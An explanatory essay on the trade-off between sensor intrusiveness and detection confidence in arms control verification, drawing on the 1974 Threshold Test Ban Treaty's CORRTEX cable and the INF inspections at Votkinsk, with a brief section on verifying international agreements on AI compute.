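# The trade-off between sensor intrusiveness and detection confidence in treaty verification

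## What treaty sensors do and why hosts fear them

Arms control treaties limit what states may build, deploy or test, and many also specify how the parties may check on one another. The parties do some of this checking with sensors, such as cameras, radiation detectors, seismometers, and seals that show whether someone has opened a container. A sensor that gathers more detail is more likely to catch a violation, but it also reveals more of what the inspected state wants to keep secret, such as the design of a warhead or the layout of a base. Negotiators therefore bargain over how much detail a sensor may capture, and sometimes they write a limit into the treaty. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, limited the resolution of aerial photographs to 30 centimetres. Any government that wanted to verify an agreement on artificial intelligence would face the same bargaining, because the buildings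 its inspectors would need to monitor hold some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

### Host and inspector

The host is the state being monitored, and the inspector is the state or body that monitors it. In the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, each country was both. These treaties set up no independent organisation to collect data or settle disputes (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*). Each side observed the other through satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspections, and decided for itself whether the other was complying.

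Other treaties assign inspections to an international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert their declared nuclear material into bombs. According to the US National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), 175 states had a full agreement with the agency by June 2020. For AI agreements, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the inspected party the "Prover" and the inspector the "Verifier", terms borrowed from computer security. The Prover can be a private company or a government.

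Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification, which is the political judgement of whether a party is keeping its obligations. People often use "verification" for the whole process. Inspection teams only monitor. They may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", which makes their visits less confrontational and leaves room for evidence from other sources.

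Detecting an object does not always settle whether it violates a treaty. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed such radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to run a nationwide missile defence. Soviet officials did not dispute that the radar existed, but argued that it tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and proposed their own definition of the country's periphery. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission in 1983, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar had much military value. Better sensors would not have helped resolve the dispute, which depended on the meaning of the text and on political will.

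### Sensors, visits and satellites

Krass (1985), in *Verification*, a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the monitoring methods that had been used or proposed for treaties by then. They range from a state's own remote sensors to unrestricted on-site inspection, which Krass calls the most intrusive form. Between these are exchanges of information and observers, "black boxes" (sealed instruments that work unattended) and control posts, and selective inspections.

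Treaties refer to a state's own satellites and other remote sensors as national technical means. The state decides how good they are and can improve them without anyone's permission. Treaties protect them from interference but don't define them. According to a later chapter of the SIPRI book, this vagueness spares negotiators a long quarrel over arbitrary limits and leaves room for new technology, but it also lets a party refuse to recognise a particular device as national technical means, which leaves the device outside the treaty's protection.

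Inspectors can visit a site in person. *Verification and implementation*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, lists routine inspections on a schedule, challenge inspections that follow a suspicion, and baseline inspections that establish a starting inventory. An inspector can ask a question, notice something odd and ask to look behind a door, but can't watch the site after leaving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI rules, rates physical inspection of data centers as feasible today, but very labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

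Treaty sensors monitor sites between inspectors' visits. The IAEA uses cameras, seals, portal monitors (detectors at a doorway or gate) and unattended instruments that measure a nuclear process continuously. One of these instruments, the On-Line Enrichment Monitor, went into service in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, after a field trial at an enrichment plant in the Netherlands. The National Academies point out that such devices also ease inspectors' growing workload.

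Unlike a satellite, a sensor of this kind operates on or over the host's territory with the host's consent, so the host can bargain over every property of the sensor. The host may also hold the device for months while the inspector is away, which gives the inspector reason to worry about tampering.

### Two errors and two fears

A sensor can miss a violation or raise an alarm over something lawful. A household smoke alarm can make the same two errors. If it is set to detect the faintest trace of smoke, burnt toast will keep setting it off until someone takes out the battery. If it is set to ignore toast, it may also miss a smouldering sofa. Adjusting the sensitivity reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both at once requires a better device, which usually gathers more information. A smoke alarm with a camera would rarely mistake toast for a fire, but few people would want one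 in the bedroom.

Arms control has seen both false alarms and misses. Ifft recalls Cold War analysts who were too quick to interpret earthquakes as nuclear explosions and pipeline fires as attempts to blind satellites. The best-known miss was the undeclared nuclear weapons programme that Iraq ran while under IAEA safeguards, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. This was a failure of scope more than of instruments, because the safeguards centred on material that states had declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access and also covers undeclared activities.

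A sensor that detects nothing proves less than one that detects a violation. Ifft argues that an international body may know enough to say that a state has broken the rules, but should be careful about certifying that a state has kept them, because the evidence may lie at a site that nobody inspected, or that someone inspected on the wrong day. Governments have learned to accept less than certainty. Paul Nitze, a senior American arms control adviser, told the US Senate in 1988 that the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence". He meant confidence that the Soviet Union could not field a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without giving some sign of it. Specialists quantify such judgments as detection confidence, the chance of noticing a violation of a given size at a given rate of false alarms.

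Inspectors fear that cheating will go unseen. A paper on the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) website describes the doubts an inspector could face when confirming that a host has dismantled a single warhead. The object presented might be a dummy. If the inspector cannot watch the dismantlement, the parts shown afterwards might come from a hidden stockpile. If the inspector may not measure and weigh the core, some of the nuclear material might be missing. Each doubt exists because the host has a good reason to conceal something.

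The host fears that the inspector will use the sensor to spy or to choose targets. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, explained in R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) that inspectors may have to check an object's key attributes to confirm that it is a warhead, and that this might reveal critical design information. A record of how many missiles are at a base, and exactly where, helps inspectors verify the count but would also help a war planner target the missiles.

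When a treaty is reciprocal, both governments have both fears. An American official who wants sharper pictures of Russian bases has to accept equally sharp pictures of American ones. SIPRI's director Frank Blackaby observed in the preface to Krass's book that the dispute also takes place within each government, and that disagreements about verification often hide disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. IAEA safeguards are less symmetrical. A country without nuclear weapons hosts the agency's cameras but never installs its own in neighbouring countries. In return, it gets the agency's assurance about those neighbours.

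Hosts and monitors can also distrust each other over the equipment. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an account of a host team and a monitoring team that had to agree on instruments. The monitors expected to test the equipment for tampering without explaining themselves. The hosts wanted an equal say, partly because a botched test could lead to a wrongful finding against them. The monitors found these requests "intrusive and controlling", and their refusals made the hosts doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate. An honest host therefore has its own stake in the sensor's accuracy, because a false alarm could lead to a wrongful accusation.

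### What negotiators can limit on a sensor

Negotiators can cap any of eight properties of a device, separately or together, instead of banning it or accepting it without limits.

| Property | What it governs | What a tighter limit keeps from the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | The smallest detail the sensor can separate | The type of an object, though perhaps not its presence |
| Sampling rate | How often the sensor takes a reading | Brief events, and the rhythm of work between readings |
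| Range | How far away, or how faint, a signal can be | Activity in neighbouring buildings |
| Field of view | The area and direction the sensor covers | Whatever lies outside the frame |
| Type of signal | The physical quantity it responds to, such as light, heat, neutrons or electrical power | Anything that leaves its trace in some other quantity |
| Storage | How much data the device keeps, and for how long | Patterns that emerge only over weeks or months |
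| Transmission | Whether data leave the site, when, and to whom | Raw data for analysts at home |
| Reported output | What the inspector gets to read: a full record, one number, or a yes or no | The measurement behind the answer |

A sensor's resolution, sampling rate, range, field of view and type of signal limit what it can collect. A seismometer, for example, cannot take photographs. The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban relies on such limits. Its 337 planned facilities register vibration in the ground, sound in water, very low-pitched sound in air, and radioactive traces, and none of them produces a picture of a base. Restricting the type of signal also helped in missile inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *Verification on the Road to Zero*, the first use of radiation detectors under a treaty of this kind was a neutron measurement on Russian SS-25 missiles,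 as part of the treaty on intermediate-range forces.

Limits on storage, transmission and output apply only after the device has measured the secret, so the host has to trust the electronics to hold it back. An information barrier is equipment built for this purpose. It measures in detail but shows the inspector only an agreed, reduced result. The Arms Control Association traces the first demonstration with warheads to the Joint Verification Experiment, which the United States and the Soviet Union ran in connection with a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. A barrier eases the host's worry about leaks, but the inspector now has to trust that the reduced result comes from a genuine measurement. Both parties therefore want to take the equipment apart before it is used.

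### AI compute

Compute is the processing that specialised chips do to build and run AI models, and engineers measure it in arithmetic operations. The chips sit in data centers, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, describes as warehouses that consume as much power as small cities. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Developers use the chips to train a model, feeding it billions or trillions of examples and adjusting its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. The first stage of training, which uses the most compute, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The chips also run the finished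 model to answer users, which is called inference. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that record the strength of each connection. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of the value of that investment is in the weights. Because the weights are a computer file, a thief can copy them and run the model without paying to train it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a rival state that stole them could erase years of technological advantage.

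Several groups have proposed international agreements that would restrict how states use this computing power, for instance by requiring safety tests before a powerful model goes into wide use. Satellites can help find large data centers, but they cannot show what the chips inside are working on. Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data center to determining its use a large leap. The proposals therefore bring inspectors and instruments indoors. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include devices attached outside the chips, such as power meters or taps on the cables between them.

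Hosts have much the same fear in AI verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, calls it the "transparency-security tradeoff" and says it is sharpest where even basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, could reveal other strategic information. As one remedy, the brief suggests a tamper-detecting power meter that can verify how much energy each chip uses over time, but nothing inside the computation itself. In the table's terms, this limits the type of signal. How much a power reading still reveals depends on how finely and how often the meter takes it.

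## Detection confidence: how sure an inspector needs to be

A host that wants a blurrier camera, or a meter that takes fewer readings, is asking the inspector to give up some ability to catch cheating. Before the two sides can bargain over that loss, they need three numbers to describe detection confidence: the size of the violation, the probability that a violation of that size triggers an alarm, and the rate at which lawful activity triggers an alarm.

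A claim about detection confidence means little unless it gives the detection rate, the size of the violation and the false alarm rate. Suppose a police force is buying a radar gun for a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour, and the seller promises that it catches 99% of speeders. The police need to know at what speed, because any gun does better with cars at 90 than with cars at 57. If the seller promises to catch 99% of cars at 65, the police still need to ask about false alarms, since a gun that beeps at every passing car would catch them all. A low false alarm rate isn't enough on its own either, because a gun that never beeps has no false alarms.

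*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, compares verification to enforcing a speed limit. On a road with a 55 mph limit, police ignore a reading of 58.7 because speedometers and radar are both slightly off, but they write a ticket above 65. They let some drivers at 60 go to avoid fining people who were doing 55. An inspector makes the same choice when deciding which readings justify a protest.

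### Which violations matter

An inspector needs to be able to catch a significant violation, meaning the smallest one that would matter to the other parties' security. Governments disagree about how large that is even when they agree on the facts, so no instrument can settle it. The answer also depends on the treaty's purpose. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders, and the United States and the Soviet Union each accused the other of letting debris leak from underground tests. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that the leaks were technical violations with no strategic advantage if the treaty is seen as arms control, but that they violated its central purpose if it is seen as environmental protection.

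The same study compares a treaty to a frozen river that neither side may cross, with thin ice standing for a good chance of catching a cheat and deep water for a heavy penalty. A fairly low chance of detection will still deter cheating if the penalty is heavy and there is nothing to gain, but the chance has to be very high if the penalty is light and the gain is large. The same detection probability might therefore deter one government but not another, and an inspector has to guess which kind of government the host is.

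The United States has changed how much confidence it demands from verification. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, traces the standard from President Truman's 1950 call for "foolproof" inspection, to "adequate" verification in the 1970s, to "effective" verification under the Reagan administration.

Verification was adequate if the inspector could detect a significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk is hard to judge by this standard. Dewey complains that it went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there. But large radars take years to build, and Washington complained long before this one could have worked. The Soviet Union never finished it. The satellites therefore found the radar early enough, and the problem was the response, because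 the complaint brought no remedy for years. The standard also could not settle whether the radar was significant, which Podvig and Woolf doubt.

The Reagan administration considered "adequate" too lax. According to Dewey, it used "effective" to mean an emphasis on on-site inspection. That definition specifies a method but gives none of the three numbers. On-site inspection also has trouble with mobile missiles, which are easy to hide. Dewey imagines that Moscow accepts a Western estimate of 440 launchers for its SS-20 missiles when it has 800. A treaty to halve the force would then leave it with far more than the 220 the West expected. Dewey concedes that inspectors at a declared missile factory would not notice a hidden factory working elsewhere.

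The United States had proposed in 1981 to ban these missiles completely, partly because of the counting problem. Under a total ban, one confirmed missile is a violation, so inspectors don't have to count. They can detect a smaller violation with the same cameras, and there are no lawful missiles to mistake for banned ones. Dewey still doubted that anyone could confidently verify the ban that the two governments were negotiating in 1987.

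The standard that verification must catch every violation is hardest to meet for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans nuclear explosions of every size. The Office of Technology Assessment had already pointed out that every seismic network has an explosion size below which it cannot monitor with confidence. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency declared that Russia had carried out tests that "created nuclear yield". Von Hippel (2020) noted in *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites* that the administration did not say when the tests took place, only that they came after Russia signed the treaty. Outsiders can't assess the accusation without a date or a size. Any explosion too small to detect makes the treaty unverifiable under the stricter standard, while under the "adequate" standard it matters whether explosions that small would give Russia any worthwhile benefit.

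The negotiators of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not aim to catch every breach. Weapon designers cannot predict the force of an explosion exactly, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. According to SIPRI, Soviet negotiators held that verification should go no further than the treaty's specific obligations required.

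### The 150-kiloton limit

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) is the best-documented case of governments granting access in return for greater accuracy. It banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from the end of March 1976. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons. Each side was to monitor the other with its own national technical means. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit.

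The United States checked Soviet compliance with seismometers outside the Soviet Union. An underground explosion sends a shock wave through the surrounding rock. As the shock wave weakens, it turns into seismic waves, which carry less than 5% of the explosion's energy but can travel thousands of kilometres. Analysts measure the size of a seismic wave, correct for distance, and read the explosive force, or yield, from a curve fitted to explosions of known yield.

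That curve came from American and French tests, and it suited the test site in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits more of it. A Soviet bomb therefore looked much larger to distant seismometers than an identical American one. Analysts subtracted a correction, which they called the bias, but could only estimate its size because no American had measured a Soviet test of independently known yield.

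The State Department put the uncertainty in estimates of Soviet test yields at a factor of two, at the 95% confidence level. If the Soviet Union exploded a hundred bombs of exactly 150 kilotons, about 95 of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

### What a factor of two means

In early 1987 Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American side in talks on test limits, told two Senate committees that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have an actual yield as high as 300 or as low as 75. The Office of Technology Assessment called the statement misleading and calculated the odds. A listener could easily have concluded from it that the Soviet Union was almost free to test at twice the limit.

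If a test has a true yield of 300 kilotons and the measurement is uncertain by a factor of two, 95% of readings will fall between 150 and 600 kilotons. The other 5% divide equally between the two ends, so 2.5% of readings, or 1 in 40, fall below the 150-kiloton limit and make the test look legal. If the errors in two such tests are independent, the chance that both look legal is 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600. For three tests it is 1 in 64,000.

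This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent, but the same study gives reason to doubt that they were. Most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests came from the bias, which is the same every time. If all the uncertainty came from bias, a second explosion would be underestimated just as the first had been, and the odds for the pair would stay at 1 in 40. A cheat could exploit the bias only by knowing its direction. Random error would not help, because it can just as easily raise an estimate as lower it. Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told senators that an explosion of 300 or 350 kilotons could well look like 450 or 500.

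The 1-in-40 figure also leaves out the false alarm rate. It is based on the United States protesting at any reading above 150 kilotons, but half of all readings of a lawful 150-kiloton test fall above that, however good the instrument. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviet Union tested 20 bombs at exactly the limit, a system with a factor-of-two uncertainty would have a 92% chance of reading at least one as 225 kilotons or more. By analogy with the police, it suggested that the United States should consider a violation likely only when a reading reached about 180 to 190 kilotons.

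A stricter rule would be to protest only when a lawful test would exceed the reading at most 1 time in 40. The table gives detection probabilities under that rule, assuming all the error is random.

| Uncertainty at 95% confidence | Reading that triggers a protest | Chance of catching a 200-kiloton test | Chance of catching a 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 300 kilotons | 13% | 50% |
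| Factor of 1.5 | 225 kilotons | 28% | 92% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 195 kilotons | 57% | Over 99% |

With a factor-of-two uncertainty, an inspector who insists on few false alarms catches a 300-kiloton test only half the time, so the Pentagon's worry was better founded than the figure of 1 in 40 suggests. Modest gains in accuracy reduce that worry quickly, though more slowly for smaller violations.

The confidence level also needs checking, because it is a convention. If uncertainty factors are defined at 95% confidence, a range of roughly 115 to 195 kilotons around a reading of 150 is the 95% interval for a method with a factor of 1.3, the 80% interval for a factor of 1.5, and the 50% interval for a factor of two. In 1974 officials quoted their factor of two at 90% confidence, which would be about 2.5 at the 95% level they used later.

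Seismologists already had better methods, which combined several kinds of wave whose errors were largely independent. Three independent methods that each have a factor-of-two uncertainty give a factor of about 1.5 together. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, reported that the best methods could reach a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 from outside the Soviet Union, or 1.3 after calibration at the Soviet site. Calibration corrects the bias by measuring a few explosions there whose yields are known by other means. The 1974 agreement provided for an exchange of geological data and calibration shots, but only after ratification, and with no independent way to check the other side's declared yields.

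In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet nuclear tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the limit, depending on the method. The same methods put roughly as many American tests over it. Statistical studies, including one at Livermore, found the Soviet pattern consistent with compliance.

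### A cable beside the bomb

From 1983 the administration pressed for a different instrument, CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments), which had to be a few metres from the bomb. Workers drill a second hole parallel to the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes the rest of the kit as a suitcase-sized electrical unit and a microcomputer. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it from the bottom up. The unit sends pulses down the cable and times their return to measure how much cable is left at each moment. This gives the speed of the shock wave, which is higher for a bigger bomb.

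For a 150-kiloton explosion, the useful readings come between about 0.5 and 2.7 milliseconds after detonation, while the shock front is 11 to 24 metres from the bomb. In the formula that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory fitted to past tests, the distance the front has covered at a given moment grows as the yield to the power of 0.175, so doubling the yield increases the distance by only 13%. Small errors in distance therefore cause large errors in yield. At the start of the useful interval, a one-metre error changes the yield estimate by 77 kilotons.

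CORRTEX needed so much access because inspectors had to know exactly where the bomb's hole and the cable's hole ran, what rock lay between them, and whether the long canister around the bomb would distort the wave. For tests above 50 kilotons, the State Department claimed that CORRTEX came within 15% of the best American measurements at Nevada, and expected it to be accurate within a factor of 1.3 at the main Soviet site. Lamb was cautious about these figures. American scientists had used the cable in about 100 tests, but only a few times in a hole separate from the bomb's, as a treaty would require. Nobody had systematically reviewed the evidence.

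Seismometers thousands of kilometres away reveal little beyond the explosion itself. CORRTEX exposed much more of the host's activity. Drilling the holes and installing the equipment took eight to ten weeks, and foreign staff would watch the preparations on site throughout. They would also have to examine the outside of the canister, which could reveal design details in some tests. Most seriously, the cable beside the bomb would act as an antenna and pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion. Detailed analysis of the pulse would reveal sensitive information about the weapon's design and performance.

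Negotiators did not adopt an even more revealing method, analysing the radioactive products of a test. Weapon laboratories can measure the yields of their own tests this way. To measure the yield of another country's bomb precisely, an inspector might need to know part of its design, and the products themselves can disclose more of it.

### The joint experiment of 1988

At their Washington summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to try the rival methods at each other's test sites. The agreement on this Joint Verification Experiment ran to 105 single-spaced pages. Each country would explode one of its own bombs, close to the limit, while the other measured the explosion with cables and seismometers.

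Soviet officials had first proposed that each side bring its own bomb to the other's site. The visitors would then have known the true yield from their own design and could have tested both cables and seismometers against it. In the final plan, the two sides agreed instead to treat the reading from the cable in the bomb's own hole as the official yield, so the experiment compared the two methods using a cable measurement as the standard.

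The American test, called Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. According to press reports that Lamb collected, its designers had expected about 140 kilotons, and the American seismic network measured about 140. One American cable gave slightly more than 150 and the other slightly more than 160. If the true yield was 140 and the cables were as accurate as the State Department claimed, two readings that high should occur only about once in 300 tries. The bomb may have been stronger than planned, or the method less accurate than claimed. The Department of Energy reportedly ordered a radiochemical measurement to find out. The Soviet test followed in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

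### Keeping weapon data out of the cable

The two governments wrote the cable method into a new protocol, and the treaty entered into force with it on 11 December 1990. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could install cables in a hole about 11 metres from the one holding the bomb and take its own readings at three seismic stations inside the host's territory. For planned yields above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site and take rock samples. Hosts had to give 200 days' notice of these tests. If a host conducted too few large tests in a year, the other side could use its cables on some smaller tests, so inspectors would keep getting data to improve their distant measurements.

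To deal with the electromagnetic pulse, the protocol required each cable between the hole and the inspectors' recorder to pass through an "anti-intrusiveness device", which interrupted any signal unrelated to measuring the shock wave. The host supplied the device from a list that both governments had approved. Both sides could test it, but neither could touch it unless the other was watching. When everyone left the area before the explosion, the host took sole control of the switch.

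The inspectors still needed one fact from the pulse, the exact moment of detonation. The protocol let them get it through a separate, jointly approved unit connected to one or two of the cables. The host could monitor and record this timing signal. Unlike an information barrier, this equipment was meant to keep secret information from reaching the recorder.

Other rules limited what inspectors could see and take home. No more than 35 inspectors could work on a standard test at one time, and a member of the host's staff took any photographs the inspectors wanted. After the explosion, the inspectors made two identical copies of the data. The host chose one and the inspectors kept only the other, so the host knew exactly which recordings had left the site.

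This arrangement put the inspectors at a disadvantage, because the host now controlled a switch in the middle of their instrument. The protocol required that the device not interfere with the measurement, and the inspectors could check it until the final rehearsal, but during the explosion they had to trust it. They also bore the risk of ordinary breakdowns, since the host did not have to delay a test for faulty inspection equipment unless the host had caused the fault.

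### Was the extra accuracy needed?

The Reagan administration argued that distant seismometers could not support effective verification, and the Senate had declined to approve the treaty partly because of such doubts. A cable a few metres from the bomb avoided the largest source of error, which was the rock deep below Kazakhstan. Dewey made the broader argument that Soviet secrecy was intense, while open hearings and a free press in the United States exposed cheating in a way that nothing in Moscow did. Even Lamb, a critic, granted that regular visits would increase openness, add some deterrence and establish the principle of inspection at test sites.

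Critics replied that the administration had never explained why it needed such accuracy. A factor of two had been good enough in 1974, but once CORRTEX offered a factor of 1.3, that became the requirement. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people thought the new system's capability was the only reason for the change. Lamb pointed out that even at a factor of 1.3, a single 164-kiloton test has one chance in four of appearing to comply, and asked what security purpose such precision served. CORRTEX cannot detect secret tests, and it does not work reliably below several tens of kilotons, because the cable would have to be within 2 to 5 metres of the bomb. If the public came to regard it as essential, it could therefore block a later agreement on a lower limit.

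In the table above, reducing the uncertainty factor from 1.5 to 1.3 slightly raises the chance of catching a 300-kiloton test, from 92% to near certainty. It about doubles the chance for a 200-kiloton test, from 28% to 57%. The extra accuracy was worth having only if a single 200-kiloton test was a significant violation, and the administration did not make that case.

Lamb and the Office of Technology Assessment both described a less intrusive way to get the same precision, a factor of 1.3, by using the cables on one or two calibration shots and then relying on seismometers. Foreign teams would have been at the test site once or twice instead of at every large test. The critics had the stronger argument, but their plan needed access too. Correcting the bias required going to Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Union agreed to let the Americans in only after years of pressure for the cable method.

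The United States never used its new rights on a Soviet nuclear test, because the last one took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the protocol entered into force.

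## Intrusiveness: what a sensor gives away beyond its purpose

Intrusiveness is how much a monitoring measure exposes beyond what an inspector needs to judge compliance. The CORRTEX cable, for example, gave inspectors a reading of the electromagnetic pulse as well as the shock-wave reading they needed. Leakage is the sensitive part of this excess, the secrets an inspector can infer from the sensor's output.

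How intrusive a sensor is depends on the treaty as well as the device. If a treaty bans missiles of a certain size, an X-ray that shows a missile's length gives inspectors information they need. If the treaty only limits how many missiles a country has, the same X-ray gives them information they don't need. A perfectly unintrusive sensor would reveal only whether an object is legal, which is a single bit of information, but real instruments nearly always reveal more.

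### Sensitivity, access, cost and nuisance

A measure can be sensitive, bring foreigners onto the site, or take time and money without giving away a secret, though people can easily call it intrusive for any of these reasons.

A sensor that registers faint signals can give away less than a cruder one. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) describes the use of a portable germanium gamma-ray detector on a missile launch tube aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. From outside the tube, the detector registered uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of a nuclear weapon. The team thought it could probably have identified both from 4 metres away, yet judged that an inspector would learn nothing detailed about how the warhead was built. A truck scale produces only a single number, but an engineer can use a missile's weight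 to estimate how much fuel it carries, and so how far it might fly.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that access, cost and nuisance are different from intrusiveness. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, and up to 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, where they watched the gate day and night. The inspectors' access was close but gave away very little beyond its purpose. They could patrol the fence, but the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, a rulebook the two governments signed in December 1989, let them check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved anything over or through it.

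The money and time an inspection takes are separate from the secrets it can reveal. The Soviet inspectors' apartments in Utah cost $1.6 million and came with a swimming pool and a tennis court, but they revealed nothing about rocket motors. At Votkinsk, a dispute once held up a single missile for days, and the factory's customer, the Soviet Defence Ministry, threatened fines for late delivery. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls that the Soviet side put the bill at $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay it. A host has every right to object to such burdens, but an inspecting state can pay for a delay or send fewer people, whereas it cannot undo the disclosure of a secret.

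### Four ways a secret gets out

In direct capture, the sensor records the secret itself. An X-ray machine strong enough to penetrate a railcar and a missile canister can also image the inside of the rocket motor. The host's best defence is to keep secret parts out of the sensor's field of view.

A reading that looks harmless can still leak information by inference. Plutonium gives off neutrons, so an analyst can try to estimate the amount of plutonium inside a missile canister from a neutron count taken outside it. The host can't crop out the sensitive part, as it could with an image, because the count itself carries the information. It has to insist on a less precise count or on a comparison with an agreed threshold.

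An inspector can also learn secrets by combining a reading with other data. Each month the American team at Votkinsk reported how many missiles had left the factory, and satellites could give an estimate of how many were at bases. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a rough count of the missiles in storage or unaccounted for, which neither source gives alone. A host finds this kind of leakage especially hard to judge because it doesn't know what data the inspector already has.

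A disclosure can help an adversary target weapons without revealing any technical secret. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, the inventory that the two sides exchanged with the INF Treaty, gives the positions of Soviet missile bases to the second of latitude, or about 30 metres, and includes site diagrams. Inspectors needed the coordinates to find the bases, but a missile crew could have used them for targeting. The harm was probably small, since satellites can find a fixed base and the treaty was about to remove the listed missiles. The coordinates still had some targeting value because the Soviet Union planned to use some of these bases for another nuclear missile.

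### What a device could do

An inspector judges a device by its intended purpose, but the host considers what it could do for someone with bad intentions. The host can't see the inspector's plans, and those plans may change after the inspector has taken the data home.

The rules for INF inspections adopted the host's standard. Under the 1989 memorandum, an item had to leave the country if it "can perform, or does perform, functions unconnected with the inspection requirements" of the treaty. If the two sides disagreed at the airport, the head of the inspection team could explain why the team needed the item. If the host's escort still objected, the team could not bring the item, and both officials sent their views to their governments in writing.

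Taken literally, this standard would exclude nearly everything, since even a pocket calculator can store notes. The negotiators avoided this problem by listing the approved equipment, much of it by maker and model, including flashlights, compasses and a Hewlett-Packard calculator. The inspectors' two-way radios could not contain parts that would let them operate on more than one agreed frequency.

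The American side had to bring three identical sets of radiation detection equipment. The Soviet side chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it before deciding whether to allow the type. It could then partly dismantle the other two while the Americans watched, and the Americans could test them afterwards to check that they still worked. Letting the host choose helped protect against hidden features, because the host might pick a doctored set, and would certainly get one if all three had been doctored.

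The host's standard has a drawback for the inspector, because a host that wants to stall can always think of something else a device might do. The risk of stalling is small with a hand-held detector, which the host can buy and open up, but it was much larger with CargoScan, an American X-ray machine that needed its own building at the Votkinsk gate.

### A legal and an illegal missile from one factory

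Under a total ban, inspectors do not have to count missiles, but they still have to recognise a banned one. The Votkinsk factory had assembled the SS-20, a two-stage missile with three warheads that the INF Treaty banned. It also assembled the SS-25, a three-stage missile with one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres, which put it outside the treaty. SS-25s left the factory by rail in closed canisters, and the Americans wanted to be sure that no canister held an SS-20.

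The treaty allowed each country to build a permitted missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile from the outside, provided that the two stages were not interchangeable and the country made no other lookalike stage. The Soviet Union used this exception for the first stage of the SS-25, so measuring that stage would have proved little. The second stage had to be different, so it was the one to measure.

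The Soviet inventory listed the SS-20's second stage as 4.60 metres long and 1.47 metres across. The straight-sided part of the SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long. The two lengths aren't strictly comparable, because the SS-20 figure is for the whole stage, but an inspector who knew both missiles could tell them apart with two measurements. Neither measurement required knowledge of the fuel, guidance or warhead.

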